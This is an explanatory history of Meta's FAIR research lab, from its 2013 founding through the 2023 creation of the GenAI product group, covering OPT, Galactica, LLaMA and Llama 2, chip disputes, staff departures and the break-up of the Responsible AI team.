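# Meta's FAIR lab and the 2023 creation of its generative AI group

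## FAIR before the split, 2013 to 2022

FAIR is the artificial intelligence research lab of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook founded the lab in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and later renamed it Fundamental AI Research. On 27 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Meta announced a separate product group for generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images on request. Ahmad Al-Dahle led this GenAI group. FAIR kept long-term research, while the new group developed later versions of Llama, a language model that FAIR had started. In 2025, Meta put all its AI teams into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

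A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. If it does this well, it can also write and answer questions. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open release means publishing the weights for others to download, though the licence may still forbid commercial use. Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run a model.

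### A lab that had to publish

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, turned down the idea of a research lab for his first five years at the company. In a post quoted in *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018), he wrote that he changed his mind in 2013 because AI had become critical to Facebook's long-term future. The company already used machine learning to choose what people saw in their News Feeds, but the methods were simple compared with the best neural networks of the time, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* (2015). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, hired one researcher from Google's AI lab and then tried to recruit Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had developed the type of network now common in image recognition.

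Around the time of his appointment, LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook had first approached him for advice, and that he had warned Zuckerberg he would not leave the university or New York. Facebook accepted both conditions and took offices up the street from his department. The company announced the lab on 9 December 2013 (*Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)*, 2013).

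He recalled in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) that his first question about the role was whether Facebook would open-source its work. He argued that the lab would have to collaborate because nobody had a monopoly on good ideas. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since Facebook already open-sourced its platform software. The promise probably cost Facebook less than it would have cost a software company, because Facebook made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg made much the same point about Llama in 2024, when he wrote that giving the model away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models.

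Openness also helped FAIR recruit researchers. LeCun told Popular Science that a lab wanting the best researchers needed ambitious long-term goals, had to give people some freedom in their work, and had to be very open about the results. In a London talk reported by Business Insider, he said publishing was "a requirement" at FAIR. He explained that scientists' careers depend on their intellectual impact, and that researchers have little to show for their work if their employer keeps it secret. The same article contrasted this with Apple, whose AI staff could attend conferences but gave no talks about their work. Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to persuade researchers to join FAIR.

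In 2015 FAIR had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in New York, Menlo Park and Paris. By its fifth anniversary it had labs in eight cities and had released several software tools that outsiders used, most notably PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. A handful of FAIR researchers started PyTorch. Less than two years after its announcement in early 2017, it was the second-fastest-growing open source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

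FAIR usually left product development to other teams at Facebook, which drew on its useful results for features such as automatic face tagging in photos. LeCun said in 2015 that a good idea could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. Facebook had separated research from product work long before 2023, and what the lab offered its scientists depended on that separation.

### Projects and chips

Scientists at FAIR had considerable freedom to choose their own projects. This works well for research that a few people can finish on modest hardware, but poorly for training large language models, because a single run may occupy hundreds of chips for weeks.

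In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on problems in Meta's AI work, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. According to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of the Journal's reporting in the newsletter The Batch, Meta was short of high-end AI chips, and shifts in strategy had delayed equipping its data centres for large models. Its chips often went to individual researchers' pet projects with no common plan. The company also preferred to hire scientists rather than engineers, which slowed its efforts to turn language models into products.

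Some of these insiders, speaking anonymously, partly blamed LeCun, the lab's most senior scientist. They told the Journal that people working on language models struggled to get chips and engineering help because he was unenthusiastic about the technology.

LeCun's doubts about language models grew out of views he held well before ChatGPT. In 2015 he gave Popular Science the example of a man who picks up a bottle and leaves the room. A listener knows that the man walked to the door and took the bottle with him, because the listener knows how the physical world works. The AI systems of the time lacked this common sense. In an interview with The Next Web (2020), he said he wanted machines to learn predictive models of the world by observing it, and called such models essential to intelligence. On this view, training on text alone was a poor way to achieve it. By 2025 he had publicly doubted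 that language models would reach human-level intelligence, as Goldman (2025) noted in Fortune.

It is harder to say how much his opinion decided. A research chief can deny a line of work resources without forbidding it, so the insiders' story is plausible. Yet FAIR did train a very large language model in 2022, on nearly a thousand chips. Meta also had a hardware problem unrelated to anyone's view of language. Reuters (2023), in *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up in AI*, traced it to the company's late adoption of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Until 2022 Meta ran most of its AI work on ordinary processors, and it had also designed its own chip for running trained models. It cancelled plans to use that chip on a large scale and ordered billions of dollars' worth of GPUs from Nvidia instead. It then had to redesign its data centres, because the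 new clusters needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity.

Reuters reported mainly on the hardware behind Facebook's and Instagram's everyday business, so its findings apply to FAIR only indirectly. They do suggest that better sharing inside the lab could have achieved only so much. As late as February 2023, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that basically all of the company's AI capacity was going to advertising, feeds and the short-video service Reels.

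Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, argued in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that freedom to explore had kept the lab agile. She wrote that researchers explore hundreds of ideas without success for every breakthrough, and that the successful ones are easy to spot only afterwards. Her evidence included FAIR's work on object detection, which went from a fast method for finding objects in images in 2015 to a 2023 model that could pick out almost anything in a picture. She also described ideas flowing constantly between the lab and the product teams. This is a good defence of letting scientists choose their own research, but her longest examples come from computer vision and translation. The Journal's sources were complaining about large language models, where a lab may have to commit much of its compute to one risky project.

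### The reorganisation of June 2022

On 2 June 2022 Meta broke up the central organisation that had housed FAIR alongside its more applied AI teams. Meta (2022) explained that a single AI organisation had advantages but struggled to work as closely with the products as the company wanted. Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who had run the organisation for more than four years, drew up the plan. Meta said that he would leave in mid-June, after helping with the first stage.

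The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising, commerce and user protection moved to the product engineering division. The Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in models, joined a group called Social Impact. FAIR moved to Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality. Its mission stayed the same, and Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun led it. Pineau also took charge of a new committee to review AI progress across the company.

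*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, in The Batch, noted similar moves at Microsoft and Google, and suggested that a central team helps while a technology is new but gets in the way once product teams can manage it themselves. That sounds right for recommendation systems, which Facebook had used for years, but language models were at an earlier stage. The people at FAIR who knew how to train them now worked in the headset division, apart from the engineers who ran Facebook and Instagram. Meta's announcement did not assign any team to build a chatbot for the company's apps. Meta's leaders seem not to have minded much at the time, since Zuckerberg was focused on the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds.

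### Three public language models

FAIR nevertheless presented three large language models to the public that year. The first was OPT-175B, which Meta announced on 3 May 2022. FAIR designed it to match the size and ability of OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use through a paid service but whose inner workings they could not examine. Zhang, Roller and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs (*OPT*, 2022). Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team cycled out more than 100 of the machines that held the GPUs. When the model's error rose sharply, the researchers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the rate at which the model adjusted its weights, and resumed training. They published their training logbook together with their code.

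Meta's language model OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three. It was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. It was also bad at following instructions. When given a direct command, it tended to write a conversation that began with the command instead of carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

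Meta offered smaller versions of OPT-175B for download and the full model on request, all under a non-commercial licence (*Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, 2022). Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the full model. Meta (2022) reported that by 26 July more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied, and 668 organisations in 49 countries had received access after a manual check of each request. The release was much more open than that of GPT-3, though Meta gave lower priority to applicants without publications or an institutional email address.

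BlenderBot 3 followed in August. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained OPT-175B further on conversations. For each message, the model first decided whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored notes on earlier conversation, then wrote a reply using what it had found. The team released the weights and code and opened a public website to adults in the United States, hoping to learn from real users, whose wishes might differ from those of paid test subjects. FAIR therefore had a chatbot online, with web search and a memory, almost four months before ChatGPT. It was still a research programme, and its makers mainly wanted data from the public. The Journal later counted BlenderBot 3 among the public failures that had made Meta more cautious.

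Galactica did far more damage. Meta launched it on 15 November 2022 as a model to help scientists, according to MIT Technology Review, as quoted on Slashdot. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with up to 120 billion parameters, trained on a selected body of scientific text that included 48 million papers. The largest version scored 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. It could also suggest citations, because the team had marked every reference in the training text with special symbols and the model had learned to predict what belonged between them. The researchers used Galactica to help write the paper, including to recommend citations they had missed.

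The model generated citations by predicting plausible references, so it could cite papers that did not exist, and scientists who tried the public demo found that it did. It also wrote confidently on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Taylor and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that language models can blend facts together, but the demo reached many people who had not encountered this problem before. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, according to a VentureBeat article published a year later. The Conversation noted that the model itself remained publicly available. LeCun complained publicly about the reaction.

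OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It too stated falsehoods with confidence, but it became the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Four people familiar with Meta's work told Reuters that the company had not made generative AI products a priority before ChatGPT's release, although FAIR had been publishing prototypes since late 2021. A Meta spokesman replied that several teams had been building such products for more than a year, and agreed that the work sped up after the release. FAIR researchers, many of them in Paris, spent that winter finishing another language model, LLaMA.

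## The new group and the move of Llama out of FAIR, February to September 2023

### The decision in January

About six weeks after ChatGPT came out, LeCun travelled from New York to Meta's headquarters in California for a routine management meeting. The New York Times (2023) reported that he told Zuckerberg, while the two waited in line for lunch, that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and also work on an assistant that could do things on the internet for its users. He warned that websites like Facebook and Instagram could become extinct. At dinner that evening, Zuckerberg told him that he had thought about it and agreed.

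This seems to contradict the insiders who said LeCun's lack of enthusiasm slowed Meta's progress on language models. But both accounts could be true, because LeCun could have doubted the technology's long-term promise and still seen that it threatened Meta's business.

FAIR's researchers in Paris already had a language model, then called Genesis, and wanted to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms, and of the attention from Congress after the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company.

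In late January Zuckerberg told executives he had decided to reorganise parts of Meta, move hundreds of employees and hold weekly meetings on AI progress. He also wanted to release a project quickly. Genesis was ready, so Meta renamed it LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI.

Goldman instead writes that Zuckerberg put the new team together after LLaMA's release in February. The two accounts probably describe different steps, with Zuckerberg deciding in January and people changing jobs over the following weeks and months.

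FAIR did not begin LLaMA in response to ChatGPT. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) estimates that developing the models took 2,048 GPUs about five months, so the work must have started by about the end of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Windows Central later reported that Zuckerberg asked LeCun to develop a language model after ChatGPT's success, and that LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open and free. LeCun may well have insisted on openness that winter, but LLaMA was already under way.

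### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Its designers, Touvron and colleagues, concentrated on the cost of running a model, which the owner pays every time someone uses it. They pointed out that earlier research had ignored this cost when working out how large a model should be for a given training budget. A smaller model trained for longer can be the cheaper choice. The earlier research recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, or pieces of words, but LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version was still improving after a trillion.

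The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size and could run on a single GPU. This helped researchers who had little hardware. It would also suit a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to billions of people, but on the day of the release, a spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Meta was not using LLaMA in its products.

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial use, and Meta would grant researchers access case by case. Meta imposed these restrictions partly because of the Galactica affair. When someone asked LeCun on X why Meta had not opened the model to everyone, he replied that people had responded with vitriol the last time the company released a model openly.

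Meta gave LLaMA to about 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests, The New York Times reported. Within days, someone posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it, but copies kept spreading. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later compared the attempt to contain the model to Swiss cheese. Researchers at Stanford showed that LLaMA could easily produce racist material, the kind of problem the legal and policy teams had feared.

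### A product group under Chris Cox

On 27 February, three days after LLaMA's release, Zuckerberg announced the GenAI group in posts on Facebook and Instagram. He called it a "top-level product group" that would "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI. The group would start with creative tools and, over the longer term, develop "AI personas" to help people. Meta was already exploring chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters and advertising formats for Instagram, and video.

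A company spokesperson told Reuters (2023) that the group would report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. The Reuters, Bloomberg and Axios reports from the time don't mention an internal note from Cox. Alex Heath of The Verge later quoted a note Cox wrote in January 2024, and Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) describes another from May 2025. Cox may also have written to his staff in February 2023, but the public evidence for the decision comes from Zuckerberg and the spokesperson.

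Ahmad Al-Dahle, the group's leader, had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020 to work on metaverse products. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported for Bloomberg that the group would include dozens of employees from teams across the company. That was probably only the starting number, since Zuckerberg had reportedly announced hundreds of moves in January. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that more than 2,000 employees had applied to join. Nine months after breaking up its central AI organisation, Meta was centralising generative AI again, this time inside the product organisation.

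FAIR stayed under Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who also ran Reality Labs. Pineau and LeCun continued to report to him, while Al-Dahle reported to Cox, so only Zuckerberg had authority over both groups. Pringle (2023), in *Three of Meta’s top execs*, reported in April that Zuckerberg, Cox and Bosworth were spending most of their time on the new group. Bosworth expected Meta to use generative AI commercially by December, and his main example was software that could tailor an advertiser's images to different audiences.

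The spokesperson said the new group would allow Meta to put its AI researchers' findings into products more quickly. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* adds that researchers outside the group would continue longer-term work, including academic research that Meta would publish. On this description, FAIR would invent the models and Al-Dahle's group would turn them into products. The Journal reported that the new group worked only on products and that it had received chips from FAIR.

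In 2024, Al-Dahle described a much larger job to Goldman. He said his "big remit" was to develop state-of-the-art models and put them into products at record speed. If his group was to develop the models as well, FAIR would no longer be the obvious place to train the next Llama. Al-Dahle said this after his group had released two more generations of the model, so his account alone does not establish what Zuckerberg asked for in February 2023. The paper that accompanied Llama 2 is better evidence because it dates from July 2023.

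### From LLaMA to Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists its authors' affiliation as "GenAI, Meta", while the earlier LLaMA paper listed "Meta AI". The table compares the two projects.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 14 | 68, including 6 from LLaMA |
| Executives thanked | None | Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, as the "GenAI executive team" |
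| Sizes released, in billions of parameters | 7, 13, 33 and 65 | 7, 13 and 70 |
| Training text | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens from a detailed list of public sources | 2 trillion tokens from public sources, with no such list |
| Tuning for conversation | None, apart from one small experiment in following instructions | A chat version of every size released |
| Safety work | Standard tests for bias, toxicity and false statements | Safety training, deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and human ratings |
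| Licence | Noncommercial research, on application | Research and commercial use, with a limit for very large companies |

Meta dated Llama 2's training from January to July 2023, so work on the model began before Zuckerberg announced the GenAI group. Llama 2's developers thanked Armand Joulin, Edouard Grave, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, members of the original LLaMA team, for helping to start the work. Six of the 14 LLaMA authors were also Llama 2 authors: Hugo Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Naman Goyal and Aurelien Rodriguez. The four who were thanked were among the other eight.

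Even more people came from Galactica, FAIR's science model. Eight of its nine authors worked on Llama 2. The Llama 2 team named thirteen project leaders, nearly half of whom came from FAIR's earlier language projects. Three had helped write the LLaMA paper and another three the Galactica paper. The author list doesn't show when each person changed teams or whether everyone on it formally belonged to the new group.

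LeCun wrote on X in November 2025 that a small FAIR team in Paris had built the first Llama, and that the GenAI product organisation had built Llama 2, 3 and 4. Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025) summarises the post. He said that he had stopped leading FAIR in 2018 and had not worked on any of the models himself, but had pushed for the open release of Llama 2. Another Blockchain.News article puts the Paris team at about a dozen people, which fits the LLaMA paper, which lists 14 authors. The Llama 2 paper supports his account of which organisation finished the second model, though he leaves out how much of the work and how many of the people had come from FAIR.

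The underlying model was also largely the same. The GenAI group kept most of LLaMA's design and training method, and the same system for dividing text into tokens. It trained the model on 40% more text and doubled the amount the model could take into account at once, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, which helps in long conversations. It also reduced the memory needed to run the larger versions. Goldman wrote that the training data included material from Facebook and Instagram, but Touvron and colleagues wrote in the Llama 2 paper that they had used no data from Meta's products or services.

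Training the second family took 3.3 million GPU hours, almost twice as many as the final training runs for the first. The group used Meta's Research Super Cluster as well as clusters meant for production work. Each chip could draw up to 400 watts on the research cluster and 350 on the others. Judging by the power figures the developers listed for each model, the research cluster did roughly two thirds of the work, including all the training of the sizes Meta released. The product group was therefore using a large amount of research hardware, which fits the Journal's report about FAIR's chips.

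The largest model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to physics, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. This was close to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that scored 70%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Llama 2 was much weaker at programming, solving 29.9% of the problems in one test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4.

The biggest change came after this basic training. LLaMA's developers had briefly trained one version to follow instructions and reported a single experiment, saying this was not the focus of their work. The GenAI group spent several months on this kind of training. It first trained the model on examples of good answers. Annotators then compared pairs of the model's answers and marked the one they preferred, and the group used these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. The group then adjusted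 the chat model so that its answers would score higher. As the chat model improved, the group collected new comparisons, because a reward model trained only on the old answers would become unreliable. The tuning data included more than a million new examples from annotators.

Llama 2's developers went to this trouble because, they wrote, earlier open models could match GPT-3 on tests but none was a suitable substitute for a "product" such as ChatGPT, whose makers had tuned it heavily to human preferences. This tuning is expensive and requires a lot of organised human labour. The new group therefore contributed something that a small research team in Paris would have found hard to do on this scale.

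It also did far more work on safety. Human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke violations of the developers' content standards, and the models compared well with others. The developers warned that these standards probably favoured their models, and that they had tested only in English. Al-Dahle's group also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because they had not had enough time to try to provoke bad behaviour from it.

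### The open release of Llama 2

Meta still had to decide who could use the model. The leak had shown how many people wanted LLaMA. Some wrote to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and LeCun to ask for a version they could use commercially. According to LeCun, some told Meta that an open model could create an entire industry. Meta's leaders began discussing the question in weekly calls.

Goldman reported that LeCun and Pineau wanted a wide release. They argued that outside developers would improve the model faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's account of a talk LeCun gave in Paris, names Bosworth as another supporter. All three worked in FAIR or in the management chain above it. FAIR no longer built Meta's main language model, but its leaders still strongly influenced how Meta released it.

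The executives on the other side, whom Goldman does not name, worried that customers who got used to a free model would never pay for one, and that Meta might face legal trouble if someone used Llama 2 for hacking. Newstead had raised similar concerns about regulators before the first release. On 6 June, while the discussions continued, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release of LLaMA. They called Meta's approach risky and compared it unfavourably with OpenAI's.

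The leak strengthened both sides' arguments. Opponents could point to the senators' letter as proof that Meta would be blamed for what others did with its models. Supporters could say that restricting access had not worked, since the weights had spread anyway and Meta had received the criticism without the benefits of a commercial release. The objection about revenue probably mattered less at a company that made its money from advertising.

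Zuckerberg made the decision. Al-Dahle recalled that Zuckerberg first spoke to everyone who was for it, against it or in the middle. LeCun's two accounts differ in wording, but in both Zuckerberg ended the debate by announcing that Meta would do it. In the account LeCun gave in Paris, Zuckerberg then asked the others to tell him how.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. Most businesses could now legally use the model in a product, which LLaMA's licence had not allowed. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users faced restrictions, which Goldman describes as aimed mainly at Meta's big competitors. Because of such limits and the undisclosed training data, critics including the Open Source Initiative later objected when Meta called the Llama models open source.

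### The first products

The group's first big consumer launch came in September 2023, when Meta introduced an assistant, Meta AI, and a set of chatbot characters, some with celebrity personas. Fortune (2024) credited the GenAI group with both Llama 2 and the celebrity chatbots. The characters were an early version of the "AI personas" that Zuckerberg had described in February as a longer-term aim. The Llama 2 project had developed a technique well suited to such characters. It helped the chat model keep following an instruction from the start of a conversation, such as to play a particular person, over many later messages.

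## Departures, disputes over chips and FAIR's tenth anniversary, 2023

### Two teams and one supply of chips

By the time Llama 2 came out, many of the people who had started the Llama family had left Meta. On 5 September 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that some of them had quit over a dispute over chips within FAIR, which began before the GenAI group existed. The report relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) reproduces its opening, and McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* summarises the rest.

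In 2022 a mostly US-based team at FAIR released OPT-175B, the lab's counterpart to GPT-3. A second team, in Paris, started on the smaller LLaMA, believing that an efficient model could rival much larger ones. Both teams needed the same scarce chips, and the Paris researchers felt that the OPT team was getting more than its share. The dispute went up the chain of command but was not settled to everyone's satisfaction.

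Antoine Bordes, the head of FAIR in Paris and one of the leaders of the whole lab, resigned about a week before LLaMA's release in February 2023. According to McKay's summary, he was overworked and burnt out from keeping California hours. His exit deepened the divide between the American and French teams, and people left both teams. Meta eventually dropped OPT and had members of the two teams work together on Llama 2.

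Bordes gave a different reason in public. On 15 March the European defence company Helsing (2023) announced that he was joining, and quoted him as saying that leaving Meta had been a tough decision but that, with a war in mainland Europe, he felt it was time. In Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm* (2023), he called the war in Ukraine "a big driver". People rarely criticise a former employer in a new employer's press release, and both explanations may be true, since exhaustion could have made him ready to leave Meta and the war could have led him to choose Helsing.

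The Paris team's grievance is hard to check. The team eventually got about twice as many GPUs for LLaMA as the OPT team had used to train its largest model, and kept them for longer. But neither team's paper shows what GPUs the OPT team was using while LLaMA was in training, or how long the Paris team had to wait for its own.

Joelle Pineau, by then the head of FAIR, told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business decided roughly every month who got the chips. She admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others. Monthly decisions make sense when priorities change quickly, but a project as long as LLaMA would have to keep its chips through several rounds. By September Llama belonged to the GenAI group, so a FAIR scientist who wanted more compute was competing with another part of Meta, which ran the company's main language model. Pineau also said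 that keeping and attracting good researchers probably took most of her time.

### Counting the departures

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that six of LLaMA's 14 authors and eight of OPT's 19 had left. In September, The Information's sources said that more than half of the LLaMA authors had left. A Slashdot reader objected that LinkedIn showed only four departures.

Readers can check these figures against Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, published in May 2025. It found that 11 of the 14 had left and used their LinkedIn profiles to date each departure.

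| Left Meta | LLaMA authors | Employer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Guillaume Lample | Mistral |
| February 2023 | Edouard Grave | Kyutai |
| March 2023 | Gautier Izacard | Microsoft AI |
| May 2023 | Armand Joulin | Google DeepMind |
| June 2023 | Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril | Mistral |
| November 2023 | Eric Hambro | Anthropic |
| July 2024 | Aurelien Rodriguez | Cohere |
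| August 2024 | Baptiste Rozière | Mistral |
| February 2025 | Naman Goyal | Thinking Machines Lab |

According to these dates, exactly half had left when The Information published its report, and the eighth left in November. The report's count was therefore one too high, unless its sources counted someone who had given notice but not yet left. The Slashdot reader's count was too low, perhaps because people are slow to update their profiles.

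When Meta released Llama 2 in July, few members of the original LLaMA team still worked there. The four LLaMA authors whom Llama 2's developers thanked for their early help had all left by the end of June, as had Lachaux and Lavril, who co-wrote the Llama 2 paper. Only four people who were authors on both papers remained at Meta.

The counts are a poor measure of anger about chips. In the Journal's figures, the two teams had lost almost the same proportion of their authors, about 43% for LLaMA and 42% for OPT. If resentment in Paris had been the main cause, the Paris team should have lost a larger share. Meta had also been laying off staff across the company since November 2022, and the counts don't separate people who resigned from people who lost their jobs.

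Outside offers were another factor. Lample and Lacroix co-founded Mistral, a Paris company that builds open models, and five of the 11 worked there by May 2025. In 2023, researchers who had written a famous paper on language models could expect to raise money or find a better-paid job, even if they were happy where they were. Google had the same problem. McKay notes that everyone who wrote its paper on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, had left the company. The 11 who left Meta had stayed for more than five years on average.

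### What came before the GenAI group

Zuckerberg announced the GenAI group on 27 February 2023, but several of the strains at FAIR clearly predate it. The chip shortage and the quarrel between the OPT and Paris teams go back to at least 2022, and the layoffs began in November of that year. Bordes resigned in mid-February 2023. Lample and Grave left at about the time of the announcement or before it, and they had probably begun arranging new jobs earlier, since that seldom takes only a few days.

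Zuckerberg had told executives in late January that he would reorganise parts of the company. Bordes was senior enough to have heard about the plan before he resigned, but neither his own statements nor McKay's summary gives it as his reason.

The new generative AI group took several people from FAIR, which was already losing researchers, and the Journal reported that it took chips as well. FAIR also lost LLaMA, the model that had brought it the most attention that year. Five of the LLaMA authors left between March and June, late enough that the split may have influenced them, though three of the five ended up at Mistral, whose appeal could be enough to explain their departures.

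The pressure to make products is harder to date. Some researchers told The Information that Meta had drifted away from the open-ended research it had founded the lab to do. This pressure grew after ChatGPT, so it had started before February. In principle, the new group should have relieved it by taking over product work. Yet in November, Bloomberg's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside to Sharing Its AI Technology* (2023) reported that FAIR, with more than 400 researchers in North America and Europe, had recently focused more on product applications for its research.

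The split probably made the earlier dispute over chips less important, since Meta had dropped OPT and the two teams no longer had rival models to defend. But chips were still scarce, and FAIR now had to share them with a product group that was the company's priority.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

The GenAI group also drew staff from outside FAIR. On 18 November 2023 The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Kaur, who covered the report for Reuters, wrote that most members would join the GenAI group. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-up and said the others would join the AI infrastructure team.

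The team had started with 30 people in 2020, grown to nearly 40 and then shrunk to about 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of reporting by Insider. It had published more than 20 "system cards", which explained how AI chose what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. After the June 2022 reorganisation moved it to the Social Impact group, its work turned towards legal compliance. One insider described the new aim as making sure that Meta didn't break any laws "or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central AI organisation, told Insider that he found the change reasonable, though not everyone had welcomed it.

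Meta's spokesperson said that the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the changes "will allow us to better scale to meet our future needs", according to Verdict. The team's former members would continue to support work on responsible AI across Meta. Weeks earlier, in its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) had written that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team".

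There is a reasonable case for moving safety staff into the GenAI group, which was building the models and assistants most likely to cause new kinds of harm. Safety staff can do more while engineers are still designing a product than after they have finished it. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, saw some logic in bringing ethics staff closer to engineers, but said a company still needs a separate body to oversee risk and compliance. People who report to a product's managers may find it harder to delay the product. Al-Dahle's group had held back one size of Llama 2 that summer because it had not finished testing it for bad behaviour. But that was the group's own decision, and after November there was no Responsible AI team outside the group to argue for a delay if it decided otherwise.

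### Three releases for an anniversary

Twelve days later, on 30 November, Meta celebrated FAIR's tenth anniversary with a press event, several articles and research releases. OpenAI had released ChatGPT exactly a year earlier. Meta's *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* describes the three research releases.

Ego-Exo4D is a collection of videos for training and testing AI. It shows people doing skilled tasks, such as repairing a bicycle tyre, filmed simultaneously by a camera they wear and by others placed around them. A system that learns how the two views correspond might one day use video from someone's smart glasses to coach them through a task. At the event, executives showed a demonstration in which a tennis player wearing Meta's Project Aria research glasses saw cues for how to hold and swing the racket.

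Audiobox can generate a sound from a typed description, such as a running river with birds chirping, or a voice from a description of its pitch and pace. It replaced Voicebox, which FAIR had presented earlier in the year, and brought speech, sound effects and the editing of both into one system.

Seamless is a family of translation models. One of them, SeamlessExpressive, is designed to keep the speaker's emotion, speed and rhythm in the translated speech, and supported six languages at release. Another, SeamlessStreaming, starts translating while the person is still talking, whereas conventional systems wait for the end of the sentence.

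These were the sort of work that the new division of labour had left to FAIR, rather than general-purpose language models to follow Llama, and they also suited LeCun's view of where AI should go. "Text is a very poor source of information," he said at the event, in a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023). He said that a person would need 20,000 years to read what a modern language model learns from, yet the model still fails to grasp that a statement of identity also holds in reverse. He expected AI to be as clever as a cat or a dog years before it came close to a human.

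LeCun also dismissed a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that AI would be fairly competitive with people in less than five years. "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons," LeCun said, adding that people who believe in human-level AI have to buy more GPUs. Huang did stand to gain from that belief, but LeCun's own lab had spent much of the previous year arguing over the same chips for work much closer to a product than human-level AI.

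### Who got the credit for Llama

In the main anniversary post, Pineau called 2023 a phenomenal year for FAIR and began her account of it with the release of Llama, which she described as "an open pre-trained large language model". FAIR can fairly claim credit for Llama, because it built the first model. Calling that model "open" is generous, given the limits in the licence, and it spread as widely as it did because of the leak.

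Pineau wrote of Llama 2 that all of Meta had "leaned into our open source strategy". This presents the commercial release as the rest of the company adopting FAIR's way of working, which is partly true, since she and LeCun had argued for it. She didn't say who had built the model. In a newsroom post about FAIR's achievements, Meta wrote only that "we" released Llama, "followed by Llama 2", so a reader who knew nothing else would probably conclude that FAIR had made both.

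Both posts mention the GenAI group in connection with the assistant and other products that Meta introduced that September. Pineau described these products as the culmination of early research that the generative AI and product teams then "magnified", or "built upon" in the newsroom version. This account matches the spokesperson's description of the group in February. But neither post mentions that the group had since trained Meta's main language model, partly with FAIR's people and chips.

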